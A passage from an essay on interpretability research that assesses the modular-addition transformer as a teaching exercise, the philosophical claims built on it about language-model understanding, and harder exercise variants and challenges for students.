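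Casper's point about scale still holds despite this reply, because experts worked out each of those accounts by hand for one family of networks. It has weakened a little since 2023 because Anthropic's researchers can now automatically extract the circuit that a large model uses for a given prompt, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes. Each circuit covers only one prompt, however, whereas the five-wave formula covers every input the small network can receive.

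Casper also proposed judging interpretability tools by whether they help someone predict how a system will treat new inputs, control it by guided edits, or replace it with something simpler. The modular addition result meets the last test better than any result on a language model, since the formula can stand in for the network's logits. But nobody needs the replacement, because ordinary code already does modular addition. Both sides could accept that the method succeeded but the result has no practical value as engineering.

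Casper does not want toy problems abandoned either. In an interview with Filan (2023), he grants that exploratory and theoretical work is useful. The interview also covers a benchmark he helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojan horses, behaviours that someone has deliberately hidden in a network. Potts, who defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, similarly wants its supporters to analyse problems that matter, instead of only illustrating their methods on toy problems and hoping that others will find a use for those methods.

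Nanda has come to agree with much of this. He wrote in his review that people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model, and that research on small algorithmic networks was largely exhausted. By 2025, when he ran the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, he had become pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering large models. These are judgements about where researchers should spend their time, and a problem that no longer justifies a year of research can still be a worthwhile week-long exercise for a student.

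### What the result shows about language models

Philosophers have used the modular addition network in arguments about whether language models understand anything. A common sceptical view is that a language model resembles a giant look-up table of memorised inputs and outputs. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, answer that the network fits this view early in training but not later, because it goes on to learn a general rule. They conclude that transformers can learn general algorithms, even for tasks as rigid as arithmetic.

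That conclusion is sound, because a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that transformers can only memorise. The network gives the right answer for about 8,900 pairs it never saw in training, which a table of its training examples could not do, and measurements inside it show that it uses the rule.

The exercise isn't enough to show what a particular language model does. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that toy networks may differ from language models in architecture, training objective, data and size. They also say that for a language model to build an internal model of the world, the text must contain enough information to learn from, and the pressure to predict the next word must be strong enough to make the model reorganise itself. They regard neither condition as guaranteed. The same conditions apply to addition. Text contains plenty of sums, but they are a small part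 of it, so often being wrong by 10 adds little to a model's training loss.

Arithmetic in larger models can be tested directly, so there is little need to argue from the small network. Qwen3-4B gets about 86% of the digits right when it adds three ten-digit numbers. There are roughly 10³⁰ such problems, far more than any model could have stored, so it cannot be relying on a table of whole sums. This does not show whether it uses one compact rule or many narrow ones.

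The training histories also differ. The small network trains on each example 40,000 times. Large language models rarely train on the same text twice, so Nanda doubted that grokking is relevant to them. He described it as a fragile state that appears only when the amount of data is just right. Nikankin and colleagues saw nothing like grokking in the checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, though the earliest checkpoint may have been too late to show it.

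Beckmann and Queloz use modular addition as their main example of the highest of three levels of understanding in a model. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect. A model has conceptual understanding when it links different descriptions of a thing to one internal representation. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such representations into facts and keeps them up to date. It has principled understanding, the highest level, when it stops relying on memorised facts and uses a compact circuit that generates them.

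Beckmann and Queloz check the circuit against conditions that philosophers have set for understanding. The circuit unifies many facts under one principle and compresses them. It generalises to new cases and relies on true geometric facts, the trigonometric identities. They count its wide scope, consistent use and simplicity as a kind of justification. They say that the circuit meets these conditions functionally, which is a claim about what it does, not about any experience of understanding.

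Most of this argument would hold however the disputes over how the network adds are resolved, since the clock and the pizza both compress the addition table into a rule that covers unseen pairs. The condition about true facts depends more on the details, because the clock rests on exact identities, whereas the simplest version of the pizza relies on an approximation. Anyone who says the network has grasped a true principle should therefore say which one, and the five-wave fit to the logits isn't enough to determine that.

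Their explanation is also misleading in describing low frequencies as accurate but imprecise, and high frequencies as precise but prone to false peaks. Because the modulus is prime, every frequency gives the same 113 scores in a different order. At frequency 2, the candidates nearest the false peak score 0.9985, the same as the right answer's neighbours at frequency 1.

Beckmann and Queloz treat grokking as a first sign that learning to predict the next token can produce general mechanisms, but their argument becomes weaker when they move from the small network to large ones. The small network does formally predict the next token, the one after the equals sign. But each of its prompts has exactly one right continuation, and its training data contains nearly a third of all possible prompts. Text has neither property, so the example can't show what next-token prediction on text produces.

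They then cite the studies of addition in language models as evidence that similar circuits exist "in the wild". Later in the paper they describe the same findings as many independent heuristics working in parallel. Their example is 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5, where one mechanism places the sum near 92, another finds that it ends in 95, and a third finds that it ends in 5. They call the general pattern a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality operating side by side.

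The two descriptions can't support principled understanding equally well. The five waves in the small network also work in parallel, but one formula generates them all and closely predicts every logit. Nobody has found such a formula for the mechanisms in a language model, and Nikankin and colleagues argue that narrow rules account for most of the arithmetic there. If a short formula did cover those rules, addition in language models would belong at the highest level of Beckmann and Queloz's hierarchy. If not, it would be closer to a good collection of shortcuts. The small network shows that a compact solution can exist, so researchers have a reason to look for one in language models, but no reason to assume they will find it.

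Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge another limit. They compare the addition circuit to crystallised intelligence, the use of skills already learned, as opposed to fluid intelligence, the ability to work out a new rule on the spot. Because the small network's weights are frozen after training, it can be evidence only about crystallised intelligence.

### Evidence that students learn from it

Learners and teachers have mostly published personal reports about the exercise. Nanda writes that at least one researcher he mentored entered the field because of the work, and that the paper had more than 100 citations within a year. These reports show that the network attracts people to interpretability, but not whether analysing it makes someone better at analysing the next network.

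The learners' write-ups are the closest thing to a test of their skill, and the results are mixed. Balcells and Feucht followed the measurements correctly but misstated the identity behind them, and the control in *Deconstructing Grokking* did not match the main ablation in size. These are mistakes to expect from people who can follow a procedure better than they can justify it. But the write-ups come from a few people who chose to publish, so they are weak evidence about a typical student.

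There seems to be no controlled comparison testing whether the skills learned in this exercise transfer to other networks. A useful one would randomly assign students to this exercise or to an equally long one on a circuit in a language model, then give both groups an unfamiliar network and score their explanations. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% with 80% reliability would take about 95 students per group, and the two groups together would be larger than one course usually is. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that the skills transfer rests on a similarity between the steps that is plausible but unmeasured.

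### Versions that withhold the help

The simplest way to make the exercise usefully harder is to ask students to predict the numerical effect of each ablation before running it. A student who knows the five key frequencies can calculate how far the right answer should lead its nearest rival after any one of them is removed, assuming all the waves are equally strong. The table compares those predictions with the losses Balcells measured after removing the corresponding groups of neurons.

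| Frequency removed | Predicted lead of the right answer | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.46 | 0.0002 |
| 35 | 1.44 | 0.0005 |
| 42 | 1.10 | 0.0052 |
| 41 | 0.99 | 0.0019 |
| 52 | 0.76 | 0.0244 |

A smaller lead should mean a larger loss, and the predicted order is right except that 41 and 42 are swapped. Their predicted leads are close, and the waves are not equally strong, so the student's next step would be to repeat the calculation with the fitted strengths. Writing the prediction down beforehand prevents the student from choosing an explanation afterwards to fit the result.

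Training networks from several random seeds would show how widely a finding holds. Even if a student examines five networks and all five fit the explanation, the true share that fits could be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The corner account of permutations holds for half of all networks, so a student who studies only one has an even chance of missing the failures. Five runs take less than two hours on a data-centre chip, which most courses can afford.

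If a teacher handed out a set of unlabelled networks, students would no longer expect to find a clock. Zhong and colleagues have released examples of both a clock and a pizza, and a teacher can make more by changing the attention rate. The set should also include a network without circular embeddings, since about two thirds of the one-layer networks in that study failed the circularity test. Those networks have no published answer key, so "neither" would be an acceptable answer. The teacher could grade that answer by checking whether the student's formula predicts the logits on pairs held back from the student. Adding a network that has only memorised its examples would show which tests a false explanation can pass.

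Nanda suggested modular subtraction as a first project, and a student can make a prediction about it before training a network. If every attention head gives the two numbers equal weight and both numbers use the same embedding, the equals sign receives the same information for 5 − 3 as for 3 − 5. The network must then give both the same answer. It can be right on at most one of each such pair, so its accuracy over the whole table is at most 114/226, or 50.4%. Ordinary attention removes this limit because its weights can depend on position. A student can test the prediction by training both versions.

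Other operations suit an exercise in which the student must also find out what the network computes. Furuta and colleagues trained networks on subtraction, multiplication and polynomials, and on mixtures of tasks, which would put more than one circuit into the same weights. They present the mixtures as a step from simple synthetic data towards complex real-world data, though each task is still a small table with a clean rule.

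In early 2023, Casper published two trained networks and asked other researchers to identify the function that had produced each one's training labels and explain the mechanism. He did this partly to answer the complaint that researchers choose tasks they expect to explain. He reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first completely and the second with some reservations.

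The first network classified images of handwritten digits. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* gives the solution, which Casper confirmed, and reports tests that intervene on the network. The second was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories, so it is closer to the modulus-113 network. In a follow-up with the same title, the pair explain how the transformer assigns labels but do not recover Casper's function. They argue that nobody could feasibly recover it from the weights, because the network had never learned it. Another participant measured the network's accuracy as 99.7% on training pairs and 97.5% on test pairs.

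That outcome teaches students to distinguish a network's task from its behaviour, which modular addition can't. The modulus-113 network gets every pair right, so its task and its behaviour are the same function, and a student can describe the task and believe they have explained the behaviour. In Casper's transformer the two differ, and students have to examine the weights to find out what it actually does. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* gives a second analysis of the same transformer. Casper thought that the two analyses gave fairly different pictures of one process and called the difference an interesting case study. Students could compare the two accounts and look for a measurement on which they disagree.

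Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offer an easier version of the exercise, modelled on an earlier series of monthly challenges from ARENA. Each puzzle includes a small trained network, a starter notebook and a description of the task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten or finding the largest number in a list. The solver has to work out how the network does the task. The series paused for the summer of 2026 and was due to resume in September.

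Two-digit addition in GPT-J would be a natural next exercise. It has 10,000 possible sums, fewer than the modulus-113 table, so a student can still run all of them. But GPT-J gets about a fifth of them wrong, does many other things with the same neurons, and may respond differently when the question is in words. The student could replace the model's state for one number with the helix formula and compare the effect with the published 86%. They could then look for the sums on which the formula does worst, starting with those whose last digits differ by 5, where a pizza method is weakest.

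*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a community comparison of interpretability methods on language models. In one of its two tracks, participants look for the components that cause a given behaviour. The track uses a standard benchmark, so students can score their own methods against those of other researchers on models for which no one has a complete answer.
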